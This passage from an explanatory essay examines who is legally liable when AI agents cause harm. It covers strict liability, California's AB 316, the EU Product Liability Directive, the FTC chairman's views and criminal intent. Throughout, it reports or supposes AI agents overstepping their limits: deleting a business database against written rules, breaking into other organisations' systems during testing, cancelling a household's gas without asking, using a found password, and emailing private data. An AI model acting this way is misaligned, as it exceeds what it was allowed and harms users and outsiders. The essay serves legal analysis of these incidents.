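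Some would go further and impose liability without proof of a defect or carelessness. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley is preparing a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents.

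Strict liability would compensate the neighbour even if nobody could have predicted the accident. But it could also make a developer pay for a danger that only the user knew about, such as Maya's flat being empty in freezing weather. "Developer" can also mean several companies. Ayres and Balkin describe one company that trains a model, a second that adapts it and a third that offers it to the public, and argue that each company's duty should depend on its role.

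For ordinary accidents, it seems fairest to hold users to reasonable care and developers to reasonable design, since each would then be liable for harm they could have prevented. A court could divide the $20,000 between Maya and the developer if both failed to meet these standards. Strict liability is easier to justify for the severe harms on Ohm's list, where leaving the victim to bear the loss would be hardest to defend.

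### Judging AI by objective standards

Negligence doesn't depend on what anyone intended, but many other rules do. Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, worry that people could escape those rules by having software act for them, because it has no intentions in the human sense. They propose two remedies:

- The law should presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
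- Where a rule requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program should instead have to meet a standard of reasonableness.

Neither remedy would lower a standard of care that is already strict. For example, a company that used AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would still owe them the highest standard of care.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. In the United States, public figures who sue must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a politician's crimes, and it invents several. A test based on what the model knew would not work, so they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. A warning that the model makes mistakes would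 not excuse a careless design. A user who published the list would have to take reasonable steps to check it.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law takes a speaker's state of mind into account mainly to protect human freedom. People may stay silent if they fear being sued for an honest mistake, but software has no such fear.

That argument works less well for the people behind the software, who can be deterred and, under a criminal statute, imprisoned. Replacing a knowledge requirement with a reasonableness standard could also make a company liable for an AI program's statement when it would not be liable for the same statement by an employee. That would do more than stop companies from gaining an advantage by using software. The proposal is therefore more convincing for civil claims, which usually result in compensation, than for crimes.

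In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept to goals and formed strategies. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they would attribute that conduct to people or institutions, such as developers, deployers and users, without making the software a legal person.

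Both proposals need someone to hold responsible. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always with human officeholders who could be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable person in that position.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

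California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil claim by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker McKenzie discussed this law in connection with autonomy. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* gives the law's definition of AI, which is broad enough to include Maya's assistant. The law therefore applies to Maya as a user, as well as to the developer.

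According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the ban still allows defendants to raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or entity was partly at fault. Maya could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the assistant acted by itself, but she could argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to cancel the gas, or that the developer should have made it ask first.

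An earlier version of AB 316 did not list the defences that remain available. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis records that senators clarified the remaining defences in September 2025.

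The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the banned defence, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an attempt. So the law probably changes few outcomes, and the neighbour still has to prove his whole case. The law does make clear that Maya may be able to shift blame to the developer, but not to the software itself.

### The European Union's rule on defective products

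The European Union gives some victims an easier claim against the manufacturer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on the buyer's computer or online. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

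If software is so complex that a victim would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it. A manufacturer generally can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control.

If Maya and her neighbour lived in an EU country, the directive could cover the damage to his furniture. He would still have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Cancelling the heating in January without asking might be good evidence of a defect, though a surprising action is not necessarily one.

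The directive would not cover most of the losses in earlier sections. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data, with exclusions for professional use. Maya's company could not use it to recover the $9,600 for paper, nor could a company like PocketOS recover the cost of a deleted business database.

Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states can restrict it. A developer might use this defence for novel behaviour, but it would be difficult to use for a failure already described in published research.

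### The FTC chairman on "rogue" AI agents

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea of "rogue" AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes him as comparing an AI agent to a tool that does what someone told it to do, and saying that nobody would then ask what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it following instructions.

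Brinsa, a consultant, points out that the PocketOS case doesn't fit this description well. The AI agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access that the token gave it. Calling the agent a tool doesn't determine whether the company that stored the token, the cloud provider that issued it or the developer of the coding product is responsible.

Ferguson's remarks are not a rule, and he said that existing laws should be tried before Congress writes new ones. His earlier position also limits how far the FTC is likely to go against developers. In 2024, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. The FTC later set the settlement order aside. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the FTC's complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know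 users would break the law with it.

The two positions are compatible if responsibility depends on what a company did and knew. A developer that has seen its AI agents misuse credentials in testing is in a weaker position than Rytr was. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the FTC is investigating such companies. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions the AI agent had and which limits applied.

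### Crimes without a guilty person

A civil court can compensate the neighbour without deciding what anyone intended, but most serious crimes require proof of what the defendant meant or knew. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires intentional access.

Suppose Maya's AI assistant finds a gas company employee's password online and uses it to enter the company's billing system and lower her bill. Maya wanted a lower bill but knew nothing about the password, and the developer's staff had never heard of the gas company. A human assistant who did this would be the obvious defendant. The software can't be guilty because it isn't a person, and neither Maya nor the developer's staff had the required intent.

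Maya would be criminally liable if she told the assistant to break in, since she would then be using it to commit a crime she intended. Her legal position would also be worse if she gave it the same task again after learning that it had broken in. A prosecutor could argue that she now expected another break-in, although proving that she intended one might still be difficult.

In mid-2026, models that AI developers were testing broke into other organisations' systems, though no person had decided they should. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that these intrusions probably did not violate the Act, because it requires intent. It also discusses Robert Morris, who was convicted after his 1988 program spread out of control and disabled part of the early internet. He had not meant to cause that damage, but he had deliberately released a program that entered other people's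 computers. His appeal failed because the Act then required only that he intended the access.

According to Liu, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer access law, and a California court may have to decide how far that law reaches. The group wants an order against further unauthorized access, not damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". The Perplexity ruling may help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, because a developer's own test has no outside user who could count as the one entering the system.

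*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds no clear answer in existing law, and *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act. Lawmakers could make it an offence to run a powerful AI agent without specified safeguards, which would punish a choice that a person made. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. That could prevent some break-ins, but someone would still have to be held liable for the break-ins it didn't prevent.

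### Dividing the loss

Several parties can contribute to one accident through choices that each seem harmless alone. In an example from Brinsa, a user asks an AI agent to resolve a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent sends the customer private information about someone else.

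Businesses can agree in advance who will pay. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects deployers to ask vendors to cover losses from unauthorized actions, and expects vendors to cap their liability and require human oversight. These contracts don't bind an injured outsider, who can still sue whoever was at fault. Insurance can spread the cost further, though some policies may exclude losses caused by AI.

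In the table, "employer" means the organisation the user works for. The employer is often the deployer too, but an employee may use an AI agent that another company runs.

| Party | What it could know | What it could control | What it could insure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | the purpose of the task and any special dangers, but little about how often the AI agent fails | the instructions, the accounts connected and how closely to check the results | injury or property damage to others, often through home insurance, but rarely a bad purchase |
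| Employer | employees' duties, company policies and earlier incidents at work | which AI agents staff may use, what training they get and how much they can spend | harm to outsiders and some data losses, through business liability and cyber policies |
| Deployer | which systems and data the AI agent can reach, and what its logs show | permissions, approval steps, monitoring and shutdown | security failures and mistakes in its service, with a contract claim against the developer if it negotiated one |
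| Developer | test results and failure rates across many customers, but little about any one user's situation | training, default settings, safeguards, warnings and updates | claims over defective products or professional errors, with the cost spread across its customers |
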